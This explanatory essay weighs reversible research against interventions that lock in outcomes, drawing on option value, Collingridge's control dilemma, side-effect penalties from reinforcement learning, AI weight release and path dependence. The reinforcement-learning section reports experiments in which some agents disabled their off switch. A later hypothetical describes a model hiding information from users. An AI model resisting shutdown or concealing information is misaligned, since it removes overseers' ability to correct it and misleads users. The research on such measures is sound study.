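# Can reversible research be told apart from interventions that lock in outcomes?

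## What the distinction between research and intervention claims

People who try to influence the long-term future, through philanthropy, public policy or science, often sort their options into research and intervention. Research produces knowledge and, on the usual view, leaves the world much as it was. An intervention changes something in the world, such as a law, a technology in daily use or the balance of power between countries. Advisers tend to favour research because a researcher can drop a line of study that goes badly, whereas an intervention may commit everyone to one course for decades. Underlying this preference is a fear of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

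Biologists argued over this distinction in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA). Climate scientists now argue over it with solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away. In artificial intelligence, funders use it to choose grants, and at least one company has written a version of it into its rules.

### The argument for studying first

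The advice is to do reversible work that teaches us something and to postpone work that locks in an outcome. In its most defensible form, it applies only when four conditions hold: nobody knows whether the intervention would do good or harm, study or small trials would reduce that ignorance, the intervention could still be done later with tolerable harm from the delay, and undoing it would be far harder than doing it.

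*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), a strategy article for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, illustrates a general version of the distinction with a white cloth. The owner can dye it black on any day, but turning a black cloth white again takes much more work, so owning the white cloth keeps both colours available. Economists call the value of having a choice available option value. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the financial example of an investor who may buy land with gold in it even though mining would lose money today, because ownership secures the right to mine if costs fall. A regulator who faces an irreversible loss of unknown size can similarly pay to keep a choice open. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this payment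 as a premium for flexibility while new information comes in.

Information has a value of its own. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser explains how the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) chose its grants. He imagines a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of doing roughly nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. The expected benefit is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If half of the failures instead did active harm, at minus 100 units each, the expected benefit would drop to 10 units, and each unit would cost $100,000. If a study could reveal the outcome beforehand, the funder would make the grant only in the good case. The expected benefit would return to 40 units, so the study would be worth up to 30 units.

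Muehlhauser calls this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder cannot tell whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. His team therefore leaned towards research that could show which goals were worth pursuing. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* describes the same lack of clarity as a bottleneck on grants.

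The remaining reason is to leave room to correct mistakes. According to *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, people are overconfident and so underestimate how many options a decision rules out. They also tend to know least about the options that are hardest to reverse, because a group still deciding whether to take such an option has not yet tried it.

The article concedes that the ability to reverse an option is worth nothing if nobody can learn more about it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) argues that delay is better than action only if the decision-maker expects to choose better later, or expects the action itself to become more beneficial. An adviser in 1760 who favoured delay without checking this condition might have recommended postponing the industrial revolution. Whether that would have been bad advice depends largely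 on what people would have done with the extra decades.

Postponement is also hard to sustain indefinitely. If a group repeatedly has the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the yearly probability of taking it never falls below some small number *p*, the chance that the group has still held off after *n* years is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. If *p* is 2 percent, the chance that the group takes the step within a century is at least about 87 percent. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* applies this reasoning to social movements that keep having the opportunity to turn political. The risk is greater when any single member can act for everyone, as one guest can spoil a surprise party. Anyone who recommends waiting therefore needs to explain what will lower *p*, or what people will learn before the group takes the step.

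### Models, sandboxes and deployment

Of all AI work, people most often classify interpretability research and sandboxed testing as research rather than intervention.

A trained AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap, repeating this until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer a question is a separate process called inference. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run the model.

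Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and reading them reveals very little. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that developers do not understand how their own models work, and has compared the tool they want to a precise MRI scan. Interpretability researchers are trying to build such a tool. They look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, then alter a pattern and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. Current methods remain limited, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

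A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Testers place a model inside, give it a task and perhaps imitation files or websites, and record what it does. The isolation depends on how well the sandbox is built, and NDTV Profit lists sandboxing among the weaknesses that Amodei wants the industry to fix.

Deployment means using a model for something other than studying it, so it includes use by the developer's own staff as well as release to the public. Internal use is easy to overlook because customers don't see it. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so an unreleased model could already be helping to build its successor. Delaying public release would not stop that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens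 to Chinese AI?* likewise argues that holding back a finished model for safety tests does not slow the growth of capabilities.

### Who argues this way about AI

Luisa Rodriguez (2026) states the distinction most simply in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. She says companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while businesses kept finding uses for the present ones and researchers kept studying them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends keeping options open by delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path, and says further research is the most important next step for many of its proposals. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates safety progress, which takes time, from capability restraint, the ability to gain that time by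 holding AI development back when safety requires it.

Advocates of slowing AI development disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities and use the time gained wisely, but he rejects a pause. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday describes a stop of perhaps ten years, which governments would enforce by replacing chips that can train new models with chips that can only run existing ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of Holliday's group would still allow research in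 internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips.

Anthropic has turned the distinction into a rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company bars that model from research on future models. Freedom Bunker reports that safety work is exempt. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the bar as covering research on the next model's capabilities, which is consistent with that exemption. Under such a rule, someone has to decide whether each project is safety research.

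### Three claims that can fail separately

The advice combines three claims: that research is reversible, that it barely changes the trajectory (the long-run course of a technology or a society), and that research and intervention are different kinds of act.

Research is only partly reversible. A group can close a project, but a published method remains published, and the people who learned it keep the skill. Much of what persists is harmless, though. A study can be permanent without changing the trajectory, as when an obscure paper sits in libraries for a century and has no effect.

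Research that is easy to stop can also have large effects. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations funded a task force on the control of its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect" on him. The two senators introduced a bill that year, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The funders could presumably have cancelled the desk study with little loss, but it contributed to a change in the world's nuclear arsenals. Muehlhauser chose the case to show how much technology governance can achieve, so it isn't evidence of how often research has such effects.

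Carter also helped to draft the bill, so it is hard to say where his research ended. Research-first grantmaking blurs the same line. Muehlhauser's list of favoured grants includes advocacy, advice to governments and field-building (drawing people and institutions into a subject). But field-building for a new audience is one of MichaelA's examples of actions that people postpone because they see them as irreversible, and *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* uses the growth of a movement as a leading example. A funder could therefore follow the research-first advice exactly and still make the kind of commitment it is meant to avoid.

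Some interventions, meanwhile, are designed to be revised or reversed. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, did so under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. Forethought credits the temporary terms with helping to persuade other countries to join the United States. A pilot, which MichaelA describes as a less risky or more reversible version of an action, is both research and intervention, since it is run partly to learn what the full version would do. Abandoning a study is usually easier than repealing a law, so the labels "research" and "intervention" may still be a fair guide to reversibility on average, but they cannot settle whether a particular project is reversible.

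### Whether anything is reversible

A sceptic can reject the distinction between reversible research and interventions that lock in outcomes by arguing that every action is irreversible, an afternoon of interpretability research as much as a war. Sunstein notes before moving on that time runs in one direction, so any loss is permanent. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the working time is gone. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody will have the oil when they otherwise would have had it.

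MichaelA accepts the premise but denies that it matters, because nobody needs to erase a past action. MichaelA instead asks how much of the action's effect would remain if people came to regret it and changed their behaviour. Some effects fade. If a group raises an issue with politicians and then stops, other business may crowd the issue out. The politicians might also have noticed the issue anyway, in which case the group's own contribution shrinks. People can also work to undo an effect, for instance by going back to those they persuaded and explaining why they have changed their own minds, but MichaelA expects this to reverse less than fading does.

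*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* gives a formula for degrees of reversibility. If *C* is the direct cost of getting back from a new state to the old one, the reversibility of leaving the old state is 1/*C*. Where return is impossible, *C* is infinite and reversibility is zero. For a national park that somebody has built on, *C* includes demolishing the buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses have to leave. The formula is a good start, but one number gives little information about how long the return takes or who could bring it about. A fuller definition is how cheaply, quickly and fully someone able to do so can restore a stated earlier condition. Even this definition fits some losses poorly. Sunstein distinguishes goods such as an endangered species, whose loss differs in kind from other losses without being infinitely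 bad.

So the objection fails, but the answer to it also means that calling something research is not enough reason to favour it. If reversibility comes in degrees, research has no fixed place on the scale, and neither does waiting. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn" and observes that for climate change, waiting can itself be irreversible, since some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

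Holden Karnofsky (2024), who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, makes a similar case for AI in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*. He argues that research on AI risk could take decades to mature and that some of the evidence may not exist until dangerous systems do, so companies should publish rough safety commitments early and revise them as they learn. He is warier about governments, because giving an agency the power to make rules is itself hard to reverse. His argument is most convincing where revision is easy, but easy revision can also weaken a commitment. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI amended its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

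### The order of the questions

Judging a proposed piece of work therefore requires looking at its particulars, preferably in a fixed order. The reviewer first asks about reversibility, including which earlier condition someone would want back, who could restore it and what that would take. Collingridge's dilemma complicates the answer, because people can change a technology most easily before they know what it will do. The reviewer then asks whether the change could affect the trajectory, since a permanent change of no consequence needs little further scrutiny. If it could, the reviewer asks what gets out of the study, whether findings, methods, model weights or the actions of a system under test.

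A study that releases nothing may still change incentives, for example by giving a company a reason to release a model sooner. Salaries, buildings and promises may also make the study hard to stop. The reviewer can weigh the value of learning only after considering these effects. That value includes quasi-option value, which is the value of being able to learn before making an irreversible choice. The stopping points come last because they depend on every earlier answer. They are conditions, set before work begins, under which the work halts until someone with authority decides that it may continue.

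## Measuring how reversible an action is

A claim that an action is reversible is incomplete unless it specifies which earlier condition someone would restore, who would restore it, what that would cost and how long it would take. Suppose a town drains a marsh and builds a car park. Its engineers could break up the tarmac in a month. Reeds and birds might return over twenty years if the town let the water back in, but the peat underneath took thousands of years to form, and spending more money would not speed that up. Whether the car park is reversible therefore depends on whether the aim is to restore the open ground, a working marsh or the original peat.

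Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, complained that irreversibility lacked a clear definition, and scientists who rely on the idea have done little to define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 papers in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part. Of these, 74.7 percent never defined either term, and nearly a fifth gave no clear timescale.

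Whether a change counts as reversible can depend on the timescale used to judge it. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In the panel's fifth report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, it is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the period of interest. If a fire destroys a meadow in an afternoon and the grass takes two years to grow back, the older definition, taken literally, makes the damage irreversible, while the newer one makes it reversible for anyone planning over a century. Both definitions consider only natural recovery, so they leave out anything people could do to repair the damage.

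Reversibility also depends on whether a substitute would do. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore what a system does, and measures it by how long the effects last, the cost of revoking the action and how far something else could replace what was lost. If an ordinary office block burns down, a new one restores nearly everything its occupants cared about, but a replica of a medieval town hall might house the same meetings and still disappoint people who valued the original. Verbruggen's scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end.

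Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The thermodynamic sense, which physicists tie to entropy, does not help in choosing between projects, and neither does the sceptic's point that time runs in one direction.

### When return is cheap but nobody returns

In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Garfinkel and his co-author propose measuring a decision's reversibility as 1/*C*, where *C* is the cost of undoing it. A decision that would cost $1,000 to undo is therefore a thousand times as reversible as one that would cost $1 million. The values are meaningful only relative to each other, since counting in cents instead of dollars would change them all.

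Suppose a minister can end an emergency surveillance order with one signature. *C* is close to zero, so by this formula the order is almost perfectly reversible. But the minister enjoys the powers, and the citizens who want the order gone cannot end it themselves, so it could stay in force for decades.

The formula fails here because *C* excludes whatever people would give up by leaving the new state. In the national park example, a local council might refuse to restore the park because of the lost tax revenue. Buhr and colleagues quote two ecologists who make a similar point about damaged land, where reversibility often depends on public support as well as cost.

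Sometimes the people who want to restore the old condition lack the means. A government could terrace and replant an eroded hillside in a few seasons, but the farmers who live on it could never afford to. For them, the erosion is irreversible unless the government helps.

Garfinkel and his co-author could reasonably exclude the benefits of the new state because they were advising a movement on its own strategy, and a movement can decide for itself whether a return would be worthwhile. But someone reviewing another organisation's project needs to know who could order the return and what that person would lose by doing so. An expensive return can be more dependable than a cheap one. For example, a mining company that has lodged a bond to restore its site faces a large *C*, but the money and the legal duty already exist.

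Even if *C* is small, nobody will pay it until someone notices the mistake. Two towns might each need $2 million to replace contaminated water pipes, but if one tests its water every week and the other waits for residents to fall ill, the second will keep its contaminated pipes for much longer.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, who studied how societies govern technology, put this problem of late discovery at the centre of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could have changed it easily, but they could not foresee air pollution or the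 effects of lead in petrol. By the time those effects were clear, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge proposed judging a decision by what happens if it turns out to be wrong. He thought people usually choose technologies without knowing the consequences, and he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon repair. The control cost is what they pay to apply the remedy, and the decision is flexible if they still have other options at that point. A decision is insensitive to error if choosing wrongly, then discovering and repairing the mistake, costs little more than choosing rightly.

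These tests overlap, and Collingridge treated several of them as different descriptions of the same thing. A city's choice of power plants illustrates them. If the city expects to need more electricity, it could build forty small generators one at a time and stop at the tenth if demand levels off. If it orders a single giant power station instead, it may not discover the mistake until it has paid for the whole plant. Building small generators keeps the option to stop but gives up economies of scale.

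Collingridge also identified signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the cases he applied them to, including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Reviewers can use the signs before a project has done any harm, because most of them are visible in the plan. A long lead time means people find out later whether the project works, and specialised infrastructure may be worth little if it doesn't.

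Some large systems also make their own errors hard to see. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners assume demand will grow and build enough supply to be safe, and consumers respond to the extra supply by using more. The forecast then looks correct, although the building programme helped make it come true.

All four of Collingridge's signs concern size, time or expense, but some irreversible acts are small, fast and cheap. Uploading a file takes minutes and needs no new infrastructure, yet the uploader cannot retrieve the copies that other people make. So the absence of these signs is weak evidence that an act is reversible. The signs are more useful for identifying commitments that people would have to dismantle than things that people can copy.

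### What corrigibility costs and who is affected

Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money and Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Monitoring, spare capacity and slower development use resources that could go to the project itself. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy also disputes the advice to keep options open, because every decision closes some options and opens others. The aim should be to have more desirable options, but identifying those requires the kind of prediction that Collingridge thought impossible.

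Collingridge argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy replies that people cannot tell from the system alone whether future mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense of flexibility. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be better.

Croy is right that total ignorance gives no basis for a budget, but reviewers are rarely that ignorant. In his own example, people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the first mass-produced cars. A reviewer can also learn a project's lead time and unit size long before learning its harms. Croy's alternative is to pursue several approaches while knowledge is scarce and make sure that some of them are corrigible. That is good advice for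 a funder making many grants, but less useful to someone judging a single proposal.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted interest groups to share power over technological decisions, each with a veto, but did not say how to identify the affected groups in advance or ensure that weaker ones had any influence. The choice of which groups to count affects how reversible an action appears. A company that switches off an AI service may lose only some income, while a clinic that has reorganised its work around the service could face months of disruption. *C* is small if the reviewer counts only the company and much larger if the reviewer also counts the clinic. Vetoes could also make reversal harder, since a group that can block a technology's introduction may later be able to block its withdrawal.

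### Two measures from reinforcement learning

Computer scientists have had to define reversibility precisely enough for a program to calculate it. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If its designers reward it only for crossing a room quickly, it may break a vase in its path. They cannot list every object it should leave alone, so some researchers have tried to design a general penalty for side effects.

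*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) begins by measuring how easily the agent could get from one state of the world to another. The reachability of state *y* from state *x*, written *R*(*x*; *y*), is 1 if the agent is already in *y* and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, each step on the best route multiplies the score by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a state that is ten certain steps away scores about 0.90. With a factor of 1, delay doesn't matter and *R* is the probability of ever reaching *y*.

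One could penalise the agent according to how hard it is to return to a chosen baseline state. But if the agent breaks one vase, it can never return to a world with every vase intact, so it already incurs the maximum penalty and has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the losses over all states:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0)

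Here *x* is the current state, *b* is the baseline and *N* is the number of states *s* in the sum. For each state *s*, the calculation measures how much harder it is to reach from *x* than from *b*, and counts any improvement as zero. Krakovna and colleagues tested the two penalties in a small grid where a box blocked the agent's way. Agents with the simple penalty took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where nothing could move it. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

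Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts with a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not trying to achieve. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

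penalty = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

The designers rescale this sum, multiply it by a number that sets how cautious the agent should be, and subtract the result from the agent's ordinary reward. In their grid experiments, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals were enough, probably because a destructive act interferes with many goals at once.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. This matters when an agent is about to be switched off. Disabling the off switch would make it better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. In one set of experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising any change also discourages beneficial changes. A version by Turner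 and colleagues that measured changes only one step ahead failed their shutdown test, because most of the effect of disabling the switch comes later.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty for language-model agents and notes that the original gives no principled way to choose the level of caution.

### Four states and two baselines

In a simplified example, a company's trained AI model can be in one of four states. It is private if only the company can use it, hosted if customers can use it over the internet while the company keeps the weights, public if anyone can download the weights, and erased if the company has destroyed every copy. The example assumes that nobody can rebuild an erased model. The company can move the model between private and hosted in one step, and can release or erase it from either state. Once the model is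 public or erased, it can't return to being private or hosted.

With a discount factor of 1, relative reachability gives these results for a company that starts in the private state:

| State after the act | States still reachable | Average loss compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Private | All four | 0 |
| Hosted | All four | 0 |
| Public | Public only | 0.75 |
| Erased | Erased only | 0.75 |

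Releasing the weights makes three of the four states unreachable, a loss of 3/4. Hosting has a loss of 0 because the company can switch the service off. If the reviewer penalizes delay with a discount factor of 0.9, getting back to private scores 0.9 instead of 1, so hosting has a loss of 0.1/4, or 0.025.

Release and erasure tie because this measure counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest counting states more heavily if people value them more. With attainable utility, the result depends on which goals are chosen. Suppose the goals are keeping the model's weights secret, earning income from hosting the model, and letting outsiders inspect the weights. For simplicity, this example ignores delay and scores each goal by the best state the company could still reach. From the private state, all three goals can still score 1. After a release, secrecy scores 0, income might score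 0.4 because competitors can host the model too, and inspection still scores 1. The average change is 1.6/3, or about 0.53. After erasure, secrecy scores 1 and the other two score 0, for an average change of about 0.67, so erasure looks worse. If the reviewer drops the inspection goal, the average change is 0.8 for release and 0.5 for erasure, so release looks worse.

Changing the baseline has an even larger effect. Suppose a thief has copied the weights and will publish them tomorrow whatever the company does. A release today still has a loss of 0.75 compared with the starting state, but the loss is zero on both measures compared with what would have happened anyway, apart from the one-day difference. Under the starting-state baseline, the company is also assigned a loss of 0.75 if it does nothing, because the model still becomes public through a leak the company did not cause.

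Krakovna and colleagues built a similar situation with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt. If nobody interferes, the dish reaches a diner, who eats it, and no one can then restore the starting state. Agents that used the starting state as their baseline, with either relative reachability or attainable utility, took the dish off the belt. The calculation rewards preventing an irreversible change whether the interference is unwelcome, like depriving a diner of lunch, or welcome, like stopping a thief, so someone has to decide which changes already under way should continue.

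One alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. That led to a different failure, in which agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be smashed, since it would have broken without them. Turner and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step only, which prevented both failures in Krakovna and colleagues' tests. But if an agent driving on a winding road did nothing for a moment, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent would get no added penalty for spilling it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes the baseline as what happens by default, which need not be safe, and leaves the choice of baseline to later work.

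Climate scientists face the same choice of baseline. Some of the papers that Buhr and colleagues reviewed examine whether the climate can return to its initial state. Another compares a world that emits too much carbon dioxide and later removes the excess with a world that never emitted the excess. By that comparison, the change can be reversible even if the climate stays warmer than it was at the start.

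A reviewer should therefore compare a project's outcome with both the starting state and what would have happened without the project. The first comparison shows whether anyone could recover what exists now, and the second shows how much of the loss is due to the project. Reviewers should be more sceptical of the second, because it depends on a prediction that the applicant often has a reason to make. If five companies each justify releasing a model on the ground that one of the others would have released something similar, all five can report a loss of zero, even though the models became public because they all relied on that argument.

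Nobody could calculate these measures for a real research programme. Exact relative reachability requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical for anything more complex than their grids. The measures are still useful as a checklist, because a reviewer who tries to fill in the terms has to specify the possible states and what the project is being compared with.

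### Three acts compared

The table grades three acts by the condition to restore, who could restore it and what that would take.

| Act | Condition to restore | Who could restore it | Cost and time | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an unpublished analysis | The team has the analysis again | The team, if the data and code survive | The time needed to rerun it | High |
| Withdrawing a hosted model | Customers can use the model again | The company, if it kept the weights | Low at first, higher once customers have moved elsewhere | Fairly high |
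| Releasing weights for download | Only the developer has the weights | Nobody, once strangers have copies | No sum would be enough | None |

The grade for the deleted analysis depends on the team keeping the data. If the team also destroyed the only recordings of an event that will not happen again, it could at best find a substitute. The grade would also change if the aim were to return to a time when nobody knew the result, because the researchers would still remember it after deleting the file.

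Withdrawing a hosted model is a way to reverse its launch. The company can stop all further use through its service, and it has a fair chance of discovering mistakes because requests pass through its computers. It cannot remove the text and code that customers have already produced with the model. On Collingridge's tests, the control cost is low, at least for the company. The main obstacle resembles the one in the case of the minister's surveillance order, since the people who can switch the service off would lose the income from it.

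Releasing the weights fails nearly all of these tests. The developer cannot see how people use copies on their own machines, so a mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nothing forces anyone to delete the old one. In Verbruggen's terms, the cost of revoking the release is almost nothing before the first download but exceeds any budget once unknown people hold copies. A court could order websites to remove the file, which would make the model harder to find and might prevent some misuse, but would only partly restore the earlier condition. Published findings are similar in that nobody can make readers forget them.

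A company that hosts a model can still release the weights later, but it cannot undo a release, even to correct a mistake. This permanence is also part of what makes downloadable weights valuable. A hospital or laboratory that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw the model it depends on or change it without warning.

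## Measuring how far an action changes the long-term course

How hard an action is to undo differs from how much it changes the long-term course. If a widow burns her husband's diary, nobody can undo it, but the world a century later will probably be much as it would have been had she kept it. A science agency might propose moving its cancer budget from surgery to vaccines, then withdraw the plan with a single letter after a month of protest. But if forty doctoral students chose vaccine laboratories during that month and later trained students of their own, the field could look different in fifty years, even if the agency could have drawn people back to surgery at modest cost.

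Reviewers therefore need a second scale, separate from reversibility, that measures how much the likely long-run outcomes differ between taking an action and not taking it.

The two scales can diverge even for human extinction, the standard example of an irreversible event, because humans would remain extinct even if another civilisation replaced ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. If those civilisations were as good as ours on average, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75 percent less than if nothing came after us.

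### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in a way that suits this second scale. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Extinction meets this definition, and so would a wave of space settlement in which independent groups left in different directions and could never coordinate again.

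Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives an older definition, under which key aspects of the future are locked in when they are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid it because it depends on who could make the change. A dictator might be able to abolish the state religion at any time but be certain never to want to. The religion is then arguably not locked in under Ord's definition, but it is under theirs. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains willing to reconsider.

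Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, can illustrate the definition, though Finnveden and his co-authors do not use it this way. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

and the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Four equally likely outcomes carry 2 bits. If some event raises one of them to 85 percent and leaves 5 percent for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits.

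However, entropy doesn't measure which outcome is likely. If a treaty moves the world from an 85 percent chance of outcome A to an 85 percent chance of outcome B, the entropy stays the same, even though the treaty has redirected the future. We can measure how much probability has moved by adding up the absolute changes in the four probabilities and halving the total.

| Probabilities before and after (percent) | Fall in entropy | Probability moved |
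|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 to 85, 5, 5, 5 | 1.15 bits | 60 points |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 to 5, 85, 5, 5 | None | 80 points |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 to 25, 25, 25, 25 | Entropy rises by 1.15 bits | 60 points |

The last row describes an event that reopens a settled question, such as the fall of a dynasty. It changes the trajectory as much as the first row does, but it is the opposite of lock-in. Neither number depends on whether the favoured outcome is good. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses about the ideal future, because they may contain errors nobody can see yet.

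### Revealing an outcome and fixing it

An action can make people surer of an outcome by revealing it or by causing it, and only causing it counts as lock-in. Because research is supposed to reduce uncertainty, a careless reader could miss this difference and take the definition to mean that every successful study is a lock-in. Suppose a geologist discovers that a valley is sinking and will be under water within a century, and an engineer dams a different valley. The villagers in both valleys become far surer that they will lose their homes, but only the engineer has changed what will happen to them.

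To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to specify whose uncertainty counts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman judge stability by the probabilities a hyper-informed observer would give. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. Their definition of lock-in makes most sense with the same observer, who already knew the ground was sinking. The geologist's report therefore doesn't change the observer's forecast, but the dam does, unless the observer had expected it.

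The geologist's report can still change the valley's future if people act on it. If the villagers read it and build a sea wall, the observer has to revise the forecast. Most applied research is meant to affect the world this way. Suppose an interpretability team finds that a company's model hides information from its users. The model did so before anyone looked, and the finding affects the long run only through what the company, its rivals or a regulator then does. A reviewer who cannot consult a hyper-informed observer can at least ask what would have been true without the study and who is likely to behave differently because of it.

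### Arthur's buyers

Much of the theory of how small events acquire lasting effects comes from the economist Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. At first they drive on both sides. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, and a dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side that is. After that, offering individual drivers a small reward to switch would achieve nothing. Driving on a given side has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people do it.

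In Arthur's formal model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but an observer cannot predict the order in which they arrive. Each sale of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers. Suppose, for example, that buyers who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, that the other buyers value them the other way around, and that each sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for all later buyers.

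At first, buyers choose the technology they prefer, and the gap in sales between the two rises and falls at random. Once B leads by 21 sales, its lead is worth 2.1 points, which outweighs the 2-point preference of the buyers who like A. From then on, every buyer chooses B and its lead keeps growing.

Before either side reaches that point, A's chance of winning the whole market is (*d* + 21)/42, where *d* is its current lead. The chance starts at 50 percent. One extra sale raises it to about 52 percent, and a sponsor who gave A a head start of ten sales would raise it to about 74 percent. In this model, a late sale changes A's chance as much as an early one until the market tips, after which single sales have no effect.

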